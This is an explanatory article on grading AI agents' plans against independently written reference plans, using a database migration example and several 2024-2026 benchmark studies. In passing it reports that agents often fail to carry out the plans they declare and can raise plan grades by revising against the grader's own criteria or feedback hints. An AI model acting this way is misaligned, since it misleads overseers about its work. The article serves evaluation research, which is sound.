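# Grading an AI agent's plan against a generated reference plan

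## What a reference plan is and how it grades an agent

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps, such as searching files, calling other software, filling in web forms and running code. Many agents write a plan first. A *plan* is the set of steps an agent proposes for a task, with their order or dependencies, before it carries any of them out. One way to grade a plan is to have a person, a planning program or another language model solve the same task without seeing the agent's answer, and then compare the two solutions. This separate solution is the *reference plan*, which many papers call a gold plan. The agent's own plan is the *candidate plan*.

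The procedure has four steps: solve the task independently, check that solution, compare the agent's plan with it, and turn the comparison into a grade. The check matters because any error in the reference plan carries over into the grades.

Teachers have long graded this way with answer keys, which work well when each question has one right answer. Translation is harder to grade because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a score that counts how many words and short runs of words in a machine translation also occur in human translations of the same sentence, and penalizes output that is too short. Researchers could then compare two translation systems without hiring readers each time, but a good translation in unexpected words scored badly. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal,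 2025) applies a similar idea to plans. It treats a plan as a piece of language and measures how much a model's list of actions overlaps with a list from a planning program, which is software that searches for a plan from a formal description of the possible actions, the starting state and the goal.

The analogy with translation is limited because translations are better or worse, whereas a plan either works or fails, and its similarity to another plan does not show which. A *valid plan* is one that an agent can carry out to reach the goal without breaking any of the task's constraints. Armony and colleagues test validity directly, with a program that simulates a plan action by action and stops at the first illegal one. In one of their examples, the model's plan fails at the first action, picking up a block from the table, because the block is not on the table. In their experiments, 58.3%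 of the invalid plans broke a rule with the first action.

### A database migration as the running example

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new table structure, which engineers call a migration. Three agents get the task. They must not lose any customer records, even if the migration stops halfway, and they must tell the users when the work is done. An engineer who has not seen any agent's answer writes the reference plan, R. The agents submit candidate plans A, B and C.

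| Step | R (reference) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Back up | Enter maintenance mode | Enter maintenance mode | Create a replica that keeps receiving new writes |
| 2 | Enter maintenance mode | Back up | Migrate | Migrate the replica |
| 3 | Migrate | Migrate | Check row counts | Check row counts |
| 4 | Check row counts | Check row counts | Lift maintenance mode | Switch traffic to the replica |
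| 5 | Lift maintenance mode | Lift maintenance mode | Notify users | Notify users |
| 6 | Notify users | Notify users | | |

Maintenance mode temporarily shuts users out so that nobody changes data during the work. The row count is a crude check that each table holds as many records afterwards as before.

A swaps the first two steps of R and is valid. B leaves out the backup. Should the migration fail halfway, the company has one damaged copy of its data and nothing to restore it from, so B is invalid. C has neither a backup nor a maintenance window, and it is valid all the same. A replica is a second live copy of the database. The original stays in service until the replica has passed its check, and a failed migration costs the company nothing but the replica. A good grader would pass A and C and fail B, which is awkward for a grader that counts matching steps, because B looks far more like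 R than C does. (R itself has a flaw in the order of its first two steps, though it takes a close reading to find.)

### Plan, trajectory and outcome

Suppose the agent that wrote B carries it out and the migration happens to run smoothly. The row counts agree, the application comes back, and the users get their message. B's result is then as good as A's.

That result is the *outcome*, the state of the world once the agent has finished. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent says it booked the flight. The guide distinguishes the outcome from the transcript, or *trajectory*, which is the record of the steps the agent took, including its tool calls and intermediate results.

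A grader that checks the plan can stop B before anyone touches the database. Outcome grading can catch B only after a run, and on a live customer database that run would already have destroyed the records.

Plan grading also helps locate a failure. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguish plan quality (whether the plan suits the goal) from plan adherence (whether the agent followed it). They point out that an agent can exactly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem. An agent can also fail because it departs from a good plan, and the two failures look the same if you see only the outcome.

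*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested execution separately from planning by giving agents good plans for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the essential intermediate goals for each task. A model turned these goals into readable plans, and the researchers corrected the wording by hand. Even with these plans, the small model gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, claude-haiku-4.5 completed 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 completed 17.3%. Someone who saw only the outcomes might well have tried to improve the planner. The percentages deserve little weight today because all three are cheap models from 2025 and a language model judged whether they succeeded.

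Agents also depart from the plans they write. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then passed each plan to a generic loop that picks one action at a time from the latest observation. A rule-based checker counted a trajectory as faithful if it contained every declared step in the declared order, even with extra actions in between. This criterion is strict, since an agent that sensibly drops one needless step counts as unfaithful. The share of faithful trajectories ran from 12% (Gemma on software repairs) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4 on web tasks). Longer plans were followed less often. On simulated household tasks, Gemma kept to about half of its plans of four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of those with eight or more. When Oota and colleagues replaced the generic loop with executors that enforce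 the structure of the plan, success on the household tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.92. Some of that gain may have come from extra attempts rather than from faithfulness, because the executor that did best there tries several plans and keeps the most promising run.

A plan grade doesn't measure how well the agent will carry out the plan. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest reading plan grades alongside task results. A low plan grade points to a problem in the planning, while a high plan grade with poor task results points to a problem in whatever carries out the plan. The researchers also tested whether better plan grades bring better outcomes. On 200 tasks from each of two simulated environments, an agent wrote a plan and revised it after one round of criticism, and the same executor ran both versions. Outcomes improved slightly for all three models in both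 environments. For GPT-4o in one environment, the share of plans that the grader called correct rose from 35.0% to 65.5%, while the average task reward rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The rise in plan grades is probably overstated, because the agents revised their plans against the grader's own criteria.

### The four steps in practice

*Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) applies the whole procedure to 600 questions that a manager might ask about a company's customer calls, such as how the rate of escalated complaints differs by time zone. To answer each question, an agent has to combine database queries with searches through call transcripts.

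They first fix the form of a plan. Step *k* is a triple (*t*, *p*, *D*), where *t* is the tool, *p* is the instruction for the tool, and *D* is the set of earlier steps that must finish before step *k* can start. *D* may contain only numbers lower than *k*, so no two steps can wait for each other. In one of their plans, steps 4 and 5 fetch two different quality scores for the same calls. Both wait for step 3 but not for each other, so they can run in parallel. A plain numbered list, like the ones in the migration example, orders every pair of steps whether or not the task requires it.

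*Solving the task.* A language model drafts a plan in a single attempt.

GPT-4o checks the draft solution step by step and tags faults such as a wrong tool or a repeated detail. The same model, given a separate prompt, then repairs them. This loop ends when a full pass changes nothing, or after four passes, and expert annotators review the result. Nobody runs the plan during the loop, so reviewers have to spot any step that reads well but would fail on the real database.

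*Comparing.* Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the candidate and the reference and works out how many steps match. Three numbers express the result:

- *Precision* is the share of the candidate's steps that have a match in the reference. Superfluous steps lower it.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference's steps that have a match in the candidate. Omissions lower it.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low.

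If a candidate plan has eight steps, the reference plan has ten, and six steps match, precision is 6/8 = 0.75, recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67.

Nathan and colleagues convert F1 into seven grades, from "Extremely Good" above 95% down to "Extremely Bad" at 30% or less. A plan that software cannot read gets the lowest grade whatever its F1. On the 500 test questions, o3-mini, the best of 14 models, earned one of the top two grades (an F1 above 85%) for 49.75% of its plans. These grades measure closeness to the reference plans, so some of the other plans may have been good.

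The reference and the agent's plan must be written independently. The person or program that writes the reference must not see the agent's plan, or the reference will start to resemble it, and the agent must not see the reference, or it can copy it. Sun and colleagues keep their references hidden from the models they test. For each of the 1,109 tasks that call for a complete plan, two reviewers separately checked the material behind the reference, and a third settled disagreements. They still describe a reference as one feasible solution rather than the only path.

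The *reference solution* that Anthropic's guide recommends for every task serves a different purpose from a reference plan. It is a known working output that passes all the graders, which proves that the task is solvable and the graders work. The agent's answer doesn't have to resemble it.

### Who compares, and how the grade can be wrong

Grading is *reference-based* if the grader is given a reference solution and *reference-free* if it is not. Jia and colleagues use reference-free grading, so their graders judge the plan from only the goal and the agent's record. In both cases the grader is often a *model judge*, a language model instructed to grade another system's output. For example, a judge prompt in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction* (2026) supplies the agent's plan and a gold plan from a real service dialogue. The judge has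 to decide whether both plans begin with the same kind of action, either a reply to the customer or a tool call, and then whether the details agree, including the tool's name and main parameters.

Sometimes the model that grades the plan also wrote the reference, which is then called a *self-generated reference*. If the model misinterpreted the task when solving it, it may make the same mistake when grading.

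A grader can make two kinds of error. A *false rejection* is a valid plan that it grades as wrong, as when it fails candidate C for having no backup step. A *false acceptance* is an invalid plan that it grades as right, as when it passes B because five of the six reference steps are there. *Coverage* is the share of an agent's valid plans that the grader accepts as matching the reference. It depends on the agent as much as on the reference. Coverage against R will be high for an agent that always migrates behind a maintenance page and low for one that tends to use replicas, though both may plan equally well.

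Sun and colleagues use precision and recall in a different sense when evaluating their judge, counting the verdicts that agree with a human's rather than the plan steps that match a reference.

*Cohen's kappa* is the usual measure of agreement between two graders, such as a model judge and an engineer, and it corrects for chance. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. Two graders who each pass 90% of plans at random will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two graders with those pass rates agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

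## When a reference plan is the right way to grade

A reference plan is most useful when nobody can check the agent's plan directly. If a program can work out whether the plan is valid, comparing it with another plan adds a source of error and little information. Without a reference, a program can simulate the plan or check it against a list of constraints, an agent can carry it out so that someone can test the result, or a model judge can assess it. Each of these four methods needs something that many tasks lack.

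### How fast valid plans multiply

Suppose the migration task involves two independent chains of work. One is to back up, migrate and check the row counts. The other is to draft the message to users, get it approved and translate it. Within each chain, each step has to wait for the one before it.

A numbered list could put the six steps in 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 valid orders. The order within each chain is fixed, so each way of assigning three of the six places to the first chain gives exactly one order. A reference plan written as one sequence covers only one of the 20 orders, or 5%. Two chains of five steps each give 252 orders, and three chains of three give 1,680. These counts include only plans with the same steps, so they leave out plans like C that solve the problem in another way.

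Coverage can still be far higher than 5%. If an agent always finishes one chain before it starts the other, only two of the 20 orders occur, and the reference may well be one of them. A reference that records dependencies, like those of Nathan and colleagues, isn't limited to one order (see "Grading when several plans are valid").

### Simulating the plan

A formal validator can handle all 20 orders. It needs a model of the task in a language such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). For every action, an engineer specifies the preconditions that must hold before it and the effects that hold afterwards. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid plan formally. Let γ(*s*, *a*) be the state that results when an agent takes action *a* in state *s*. If the preconditions of *a* don't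 hold in *s*, γ(*s*, *a*) is undefined. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ takes the world from the starting state *s*₀ through *s*₁ = γ(*s*₀, *a*₁), *s*₂ = γ(*s*₁, *a*₂) and so on. The plan is valid if all of these states are defined and the last one satisfies the goal. VAL (Howey and colleagues, 2004) is a program that checks PDDL plans in this way.

In the migration example, the engineer could give "migrate the original database" two preconditions: maintenance mode is on, and a backup exists. Plan A then passes, and B fails at its second step. C passes only if the engineer also described the replica actions. Otherwise the validator rejects C, a good plan, because the model doesn't define its first step, so a formal model can cause false rejections too.

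A validator can also show how a plan fails. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, tested the model DeepSeek V3 on finding a path between two rooms on an 8×8 grid. With ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, 48% of its plans broke no rule, 41% also reached the goal, and 37% did so in the fewest possible steps. Kumar and Cohen call the first group valid, a looser use of the word than the one here. Like the program that Armony and colleagues used, their simulator stops at the first illegal action, because the state after it is undefined.

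Formal models also let evaluators set tasks that have no solution. Ten of the 50 tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote were impossible, and the systems they tested identified them as impossible in fewer than 10% of episodes. Nobody can write a reference plan for an impossible task, but if someone can prove the task is impossible, the reference answer can be that no plan exists.

The drawback is that a validator needs a model of the task. Kumar and Cohen needed a different oracle for each kind of puzzle, even though the puzzles had only a handful of rules. A validator also can't check anything the model leaves out. If no precondition mentions disk space, a plan that fills the disk will pass.

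Plans in ordinary language need translating before a formal verifier can check them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made the translation easier by telling the agents the exact names of the objects and actions. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) used a formal verifier for PDDL plans, but for tasks in natural language it either recast the task in PDDL or compared the answer with an expected one.

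### Checking the constraints

Listing what a good plan must satisfy is often easier than modeling every action. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. Its checker applies five constraints from the user's request (budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport) and eight common-sense rules, such as that each day's activities must be in that day's city. GPT-4-Turbo first converts the agent's written itinerary into a structured form, and scripts then check it. A plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint that applies.

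Graduate students wrote a reference plan for every request in the benchmark, spending about 12 minutes on each, or some 245 hours in total. Xie and colleagues used these plans to make sure that every request has a solution and to set budgets tight enough to be a challenge. They did not use them for grading.

Partial credit can be as misleading here as it is when counting matching steps. When GPT-4-Turbo was given all the travel information it needed, it satisfied 80.6% of the individual common-sense rules, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all of them and only 4.4% passed the whole test. That model is now out of date, but full passes are still hard to get. In *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), a system of cooperating agents passed 36.8% of the requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for ReAct.

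A list of constraints can have loopholes. For example, an itinerary without hotels will stay within most budgets. *HiMAP-Travel* explains that the evaluator prevents this by failing all the user's constraints if key information is missing or isn't in the travel database. A checker can't test a requirement that nobody wrote down, and it will enforce a questionable one as strictly as any other. In TravelPlanner, a plan fails if the traveler eats at the same restaurant twice. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about common sense and that the rules reflect their own consensus. The conversion by GPT-4-Turbo is another weak point, because a good plan can fail if the model leaves out a hotel.

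The most important constraint for the migration is that no step may change the only copy of the customer data. Plans A and C satisfy it, but B doesn't. Whoever writes this constraint needs to have thought about what the backup is for.

### Testing the end state

Testing the end state after a run allows the steps to come in any order and can pass a solution that nobody foresaw. But it requires a safe place to run the agent, and usually more than one run. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the agent. It is even weaker evidence about the plan, because agents often don't carry out the plans they declare, as Oota and colleagues found.

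The end state also doesn't show how the agent got there. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the goal after taking an illegal action.

An end-state test doesn't fully solve the problem of unexpected solutions either, because somebody has to decide which end states count as success. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test recorded a failure, although Anthropic thought the user got a better solution.

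### Asking a model judge without a reference

A model judge that grades without a reference plan needs the least preparation. One example is the plan-quality judge in Jia and colleagues' Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) framework. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, extracts the plan from the agent's record and scores it from 0 to 3. A plan scores highest if it divides the goal into as few workable subtasks as possible, chooses the most suitable tool for each and gives the right amount of detail, so a valid but roundabout plan can lose points.

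One person scored the plans in 59 records from a research agent, and another verified the scores. When Jia and colleagues merged the two middle scores, the judge agreed with the human on 41 of the 59 records (69.5%), with no correction for chance. On the original four-point scale, it came within one point of the human 96.6% of the time. But a judge that always answered 1 would be within one point of every human score except 3, so the correlation of 0.67 is more informative. It suggests that the judge can rank plans roughly but shouldn't decide alone whether a particular plan goes ahead.

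The judge was worse at finding specific faults. Human annotators had marked 14 planning errors in these records, and the judge found 10 of them. Its reported precision of 0.37 implies that it also raised about 17 flags that matched no marked error. Some of those flags may have been correct, because Jia and colleagues found that the annotators had missed errors. Fourteen errors are also too few for a firm estimate.

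The judge's grades also varied between runs. Over five runs on the same records, its Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that allows more than two graders, was 0.63, the lowest of the six judges. Automatically rewriting the prompt raised alpha to 0.81, but higher consistency doesn't mean the grades are correct.

Two of the three agent systems in the study didn't show explicit plans in their records, so Jia and colleagues didn't use the plan-quality judge on them. Probably the best argument for giving a judge a reference is that it can supply facts missing from the record, such as whether the company has enough storage for a second copy of its database. An engineer who works there will know this and will write a reference plan that reflects it.

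### Designing a task with one solution

Exact matching is fair if a task has only one valid plan. Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2024) set out to write such tasks in *NATURAL PLAN*. For trip planning, they picked three to ten European cities at random, with a number of days for each, and added constraints until, by their account, only one itinerary was left.

One of their trips lasts 14 days and covers Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence. The only direct flights are between Helsinki and Barcelona and between Barcelona and Florence, so Barcelona has to come second, which leaves two of the six possible orders. The traveler also wants to meet a friend in Florence between day 9 and day 14. A six-day stay in Florence at the start of the trip would end before day 9, so Florence has to come last. Only one itinerary remains, and a program can extract the dates and cities from the agent's answer and compare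 them with the reference.

Their calendar tasks work similarly. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) reprints an example in which James and John need an hour together on Monday, and 13:30 to 14:30 is the only hour when both are free. If several times would work, Zheng and colleagues add a preference for the earliest one or rule out part of the day.

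This doesn't always work. In another of their examples, Harold is free all day and Patrick has several meetings. They need half an hour together, and six slots on the half-hour would suit them both. The only reference answer is 9:30 to 10:00, so the other five would be marked wrong, even though the task as printed doesn't ask for the earliest time.

A meeting-planning example has the same problem. The task is to see as many friends as possible in one day in San Francisco, and the reference plan is to meet John in the morning and Joseph in the afternoon. Meeting John and then Andrew would also mean seeing two friends, and no schedule fits all three. Exact matching, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, would mark the schedule with Andrew wrong.

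*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) reports that the trip tasks, too, often have many valid itineraries that differ from the reference, such as in the order of cities. It instead scores the share of constraints an itinerary satisfies. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) likewise grades the trip and meeting tasks with programs that check constraints. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark as already saturated by GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash. When models make few real mistakes, rejections of valid plans can make up much of the apparent failure.

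Anyone who wants a task to have only one solution should therefore have a program search for a second one. This is easy for trips, because even ten cities can be visited in only 3,628,800 orders. But a program that can do this search can also check the agent's plan directly, so exact matching saves little except some computing time.

Most practical tasks are hard to restrict to a single valid plan. To make R the only valid migration plan, the company would have to forbid replicas and dictate the order of the steps, and it would then be testing whether the agent can follow instructions.

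### The advice to grade outcomes rather than paths

Anthropic and Google both warn against grading agents by a fixed path. In its guide, Anthropic considers checking for specific tool calls in a specific order too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. It often prefers grading what the agent produced. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, published on Google's developer blog, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) accept strict checks for simple tasks with one optimal solution. For complex tasks, they recommend looser checks, such as a model judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely".

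This is good advice for an agent that has already run in a test environment, but it doesn't help a company that approves each plan before the agent carries it out.

It also doesn't cover irreversible actions, as with B on the live database. A test copy of the system reduces the risk, but it may differ from the real one in ways that matter, and some tasks have no realistic copy.

An agent can also succeed by an unacceptable route. If a support agent refunds the right amount without checking who the customer is, the database will still look correct. Anthropic's example of a refund task checks the end state and also checks that the agent called the tools for verifying identity, issuing a refund of at most $100 and sending a confirmation. Similarly, Mullen and Gunderman check that an agent used web search to answer a question about the weather, since an answer from memory might be right by luck.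 Their test of whether a complex solution was safe depends on the judge knowing what would be unsafe.

A few explicit requirements are better than a reference plan for ruling out bad routes. R includes a backup but not the reason for it, so a grader can't tell from R alone that B needs a backup and C doesn't.

### Choosing a grader

A reference plan is the best choice in fairly few situations. These are typically cases where somebody has to grade the plan before it runs, nobody can write a formal model or a complete list of constraints, and a trustworthy person or program can solve the task. It often makes sense to combine methods, such as checking a few firm constraints and then comparing the plan with a reference.

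| Situation | Grader | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| You can describe every action and its effects formally | Formal validator | Anything the model leaves out |
| You can list the requirements and look up the facts | Constraint checker | Requirements that nobody listed |
| The agent can run safely, and any route will do | End-state test | The quality of the plan, and harm along the way |
| A search has confirmed that there is only one valid plan | Exact match with a reference plan | Little, if the reference and the answer format are right |
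| You can't run or formally check the plan, but an expert can solve the task | Reference plan, with room for alternatives | Valid plans unlike the reference, and errors in the reference |
| You have no trustworthy solution either | Reference-free model judge, with human review | Facts missing from the record, and subtle faults |

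## Producing the reference plan

A reference plan can come from an expert, a planning program, a language model or the records of finished work. These sources differ in cost and in how often their plans are valid. They also differ in *independence*, because some are more likely than others to produce plans with the same mistakes that the agent or the judge makes. If R also left out the backup, for example, B would match it even more closely and the grader would pass B.

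The entries in this table are rules of thumb rather than measurements.

| Author | Cost | Reliability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | High for every task | Good on familiar tasks, with occasional slips | High, if the expert hasn't seen the agent's plan |
| Classical planner | High for the formal model, then low | Valid as far as the model is right | High |
| Stronger language model | Low, plus the cost of review | Unknown until someone reviews the plan | Uncertain, since models can share habits and blind spots |
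| The judge itself | Lowest | No better than the judge's own planning | Lowest |
| Records of successful work | Low if the records exist, plus the cost of cleaning them | The steps worked once, in the conditions of that day | High, unless the agent trained on the records |

Writing many references takes experts a lot of time. The graduate students who wrote the TravelPlanner references needed about 12 minutes per trip, and an engineer would probably need longer for a migration. A classical planner can search for a plan instead, but someone must first write a formal model of the task. A team with such a model can check the agent's plan directly, so it needs the planner's reference mainly to see how short or cheap a plan could have been. A judge can write its own reference with almost no extra work, and the section "Using a language model to judge against the reference" covers the problems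 with this.

A common compromise is to have a model write the reference plans and people review them, but the review also takes a lot of time. Sun and colleagues had two people check each of 1,109 tasks, which makes 2,218 reviews for a team of three. If each review took five minutes, an optimistic guess for runs that often have a dozen steps, the total would be about 185 hours.

### Drafting a plan and repairing it in a loop

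Nathan and colleagues needed references for their 600 contact-center questions. A plan can use three tools: one that turns a request into a database query, one that searches transcripts, and a language model that combines the results. The references came out of five steps:

1. *Draft.* Nova-Lite, one of Amazon's language models, writes a plan in one attempt from a description of the tools and a few worked examples.
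2. *Inspect.* GPT-4o looks at one step of the plan, together with the steps it depends on. It can report a wrong tool, a faulty instruction, an instruction that asks for too much at once, a repeated detail, or a task that a second tool could also do. Otherwise it reports that the step needs no change.
3. *Repair.* GPT-4o, working from a different prompt, fixes the reported fault. It then adjusts any other steps that the fix has disturbed, for example by renumbering their dependencies.
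4. *Repeat.* The loop moves on to the next step, or looks at the same position again if the repair changed the number of steps. It ends after a full pass without changes, or after four passes.
5. *Review.* Expert annotators correct the last version and approve it as the reference.

For 100 of the questions, people inspected and repaired the plans by hand. Nathan and colleagues used these revisions to tune the models' prompts and test the models before running the loop on the other 500.

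In one example, a manager asks what customers are most unhappy about in refund calls longer than half an hour. The draft has two steps: get the matching interactions from the database, then search their transcripts for complaints. GPT-4o identified that the database also stores the reasons for calls, so the loop added a step that answers the same question from the database and another that combines the two answers. But the draft specified "interactions", which include chats and emails, and the manager had asked about calls. The loop missed this error, and an annotator corrected it.

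The design of the loop probably explains the miss. The inspecting model isn't given the manager's question, because its reports were more consistent without it. The repairing model gets the question, but its instructions limit it to the reported fault and the consequences of fixing it. No step in the loop compares the whole plan with the question, so the reviewers have to do it at the end.

The reviewers probably had a lot to correct. On the 500 test questions, Nathan and colleagues compared Nova-Lite's plans with the references before and after the loop. The share with one of the top two grades rose from 13.6% to 22.8%, while the share graded "Bad" or worse (an F1 of 60% or less) fell only from 52.4% to 50.8%. Nathan and colleagues describe the reviewers' corrections as minor, which is hard to reconcile with these figures even if the judge was strict about what counts as a matching step.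 In a separate test, the inspecting model found nothing wrong with 70 steps, but annotators had reported faults in 19 of them.

People who write references don't always agree either. For 80 questions, two annotators each produced a reference separately, and a senior colleague decided whenever the two plans fell short of "Very Good" similarity. Nathan and colleagues report 83.1% agreement and a weighted kappa of 0.70. (It isn't clear what that kappa compares, since their method gives one similarity rating per pair of plans and kappa needs two sets of ratings.)

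Human-made references seem better than what a model writes alone. Nathan and colleagues carried out both kinds of plan for 200 questions, and a model judge compared the answers with those of the company's existing system, which doesn't plan. The human-annotated plans gave the best answer, or tied for it, on 58.7% of the questions, compared with 42.75% for the existing system and 33.33% for the model's plans. However, the judge had instructions to ignore whether the numbers in an answer were correct, so these results reflect completeness and relevance, not numerical accuracy.

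### Turning a finished run into a plan

Sun and colleagues begin with trajectories instead of drafts. Their material comes from five existing datasets and from real use of an online agent platform. The work has four stages:

1. *Expand.* For four of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a harder version of each task, adds the tools it calls for and simulates a run that solves it.
2. *Screen.* A script rejects records with missing parts or calls to tools that aren't on the list. A language model then checks whether the task is realistic and looks for errors in the run.
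3. *Review.* The two reviewers check that the task is solvable, that the tool calls are correct and that each step fits the results it relies on. If someone corrects a record, a colleague who didn't make the correction checks all of it again.
4. *Rewrite.* Claude turns the run into a plan and a chain of tool calls, and rewrites the task to go with them.

The checks that Sun and colleagues list for the reviewers apply to the run as it was before Claude rewrote it. The rewritten plans are also checked for validity, completeness and constraints, but Sun and colleagues don't say who or what does this. If Claude drops a necessary step while rewriting, the two reviews of the run won't catch it.

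Not all of these runs are work that actually succeeded, either. In an expanded task, Claude writes both the tool calls and their outputs, and its instructions require every call to succeed. Claude also invented some of the tools. The reviewers can tell whether such a run is consistent, but not whether real tools would have behaved that way. The 370 tasks from real use should be more trustworthy in this respect.

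Even a real run needs rewriting before it can serve as a reference plan. It may contain detours and retries that nobody would plan for. It also puts every step in order, although some steps may have come first only by chance. Whoever rewrites it has to work out which steps depended on which, and comparing several successful runs of the same task can help (see "Valid plans that the reference rejects").

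### Extracting plans from service dialogues

Companies with a support desk already have thousands of records of experts solving problems. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction* extracts short plans from support tickets at a cloud provider. GPT-5.2 takes three consecutive turns of a dialogue (the support agent's reply or tool call, the customer's or tool's response, and the support agent's next move) and rewrites them as a plan that includes the expected response. The study uses these plans to train an agent, but a reference plan made this way would have the same limitations.

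One limitation is that the tickets omit the experts' reasons. In one ticket, a query works on test data but fails on the real table. The expert asks the customer to run it again on the real table and send the full log. An immediate answer would have been wrong because the failure depends on the customer's environment, but the ticket leaves this out. A grader with only the ticket might well prefer an agent that always asks for a log to one that understands when it needs one.

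GPT-5.2 adds the missing reasons afterwards, based on the customer's message and what the expert did. This takes little work, and the reasons may be right, but a model that has been shown what the expert did can write a convincing reason for a routine or even mistaken action. It's safer to have someone who knows the system confirm the reasons, at least for the steps that decide the grade.

A ticket also contains only one of the replies that would have worked. When a customer asks how to tell which tables the system has already synchronized, the expert could either ask whether the customer is using an offline task or name one of two pages that show the answer. The ticket records the question about the offline task, so a grader that relies on the ticket alone would reject a reply that named either page.

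### Keeping the author away from the agent's plan

An engineer who reads B before writing R will probably keep whatever looks reasonable in B, and may not notice that the backup is missing. The simplest safeguard is to finish and date the references before any agent runs. If someone later finds a fault in a reference, the team should correct it and regrade every agent's plan, not only the one that exposed the fault.

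References are harder to keep independent if the model that writes them is also being tested. In the contact-center study, Nova-Lite drafted the references and was also one of the 14 models tested. This doesn't seem to have helped it much, since only 13.71% of its plans earned one of the top two grades. GPT-4o, which repaired the drafts, came second on the top two grades, with 41.12%, and first on the share of plans graded at least "Acceptable", with 82.74%. GPT-4o may plan well, or the references may reflect how it tends to plan, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

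Sun and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote their references. It got 64.1% of its complete plans right and came third, behind GPT-5 (74.5%) and Gemini 3 Pro (71.3%). They offer this as a sign that Claude had no unfair advantage, but the evidence is weak because Claude might have done even worse against references by another author. A better test would be to have a different author write new references for a sample of the tasks and see whether the ranking changes.

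### Giving both the same information

An author who knows more than the agent will write steps that the agent has no reason to include. Suppose a team's first attempt at a database migration ran out of disk space, and the second worked because somebody had deleted old log tables. A reference plan based on that history would start with "delete old log tables". An agent that doesn't know the disk was short of space will leave this step out and lose marks for failing to guess it.

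This problem arises in Sun and colleagues' dialogues, where users often reveal what they want a little at a time. The finished run reflects everything the user said, but an agent that has to plan in advance sees only the opening request. Claude therefore rewrites the task along with the run, moving the later information into the request. Without this step, some tasks would be impossible to plan. In another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues deliberately make tasks depend on information the agent can't get, and the correct response is to refuse.

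Rewriting a task can also give away the answer. Adding "free up some disk space first" gives the agent a step of the reference, while adding "The disk has 40 GB free and the database takes up 60 GB" gives it a fact to reason from. A third option is to leave the task alone and change the reference so that it starts with a check of free disk space and says what to do if there isn't enough.

A reference plan generated from a dialogue can include the customer's next message, which the agent can't know when it plans. For example, if the agent asks a customer to rerun a query and send the log, the customer might report an error or say that everything now works. An agent that plans for the second reply hasn't made a mistake, even if the dialogue contains the first. The reference plan should either end with the request for the log or cover both replies.

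An engineer can still use what they know about the company. For example, it's fair to rely on the size of the disk if the task mentions it or the agent has a tool for looking it up.

The reference plan and the prompt given to the models under test must also use the same tools and rules. Nathan and colleagues expect a plan to consult both the database and the transcripts whenever both could answer a question. Their published prompt doesn't state this rule, so the models had to infer it from the tool descriptions or the worked examples. With ordinary worked examples, the 14 models averaged 71% on following it. Some of the shortfall may come from not knowing the rule rather than from poor planning. Adding a sentence to the prompt that stated the rule would have removed this ambiguity.

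### Keeping the reference away from the agent

An agent can learn about the reference plan through feedback, even if its prompt leaves the reference out. When Sun and colleagues had agents revise their plans after one round of criticism, they limited the critic to a grade, a list of error types and an explanation, and told it not to reveal hidden material. An explanation in ordinary language can still contain hints. For example, an explanation that the plan never confirms the new table structure shows the agent which step to add. A grade on a plan revised after such feedback isn't comparable with a grade on a first attempt.

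Reference plans can also reach a model through its training data. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data of commercial models. Nathan and colleagues can't publish their 600 questions because of contracts with customers, which also makes future models less likely to train on them. They released a separate set of 200 questions with reference plans, but a good score on those will mean less once models could have trained on them.

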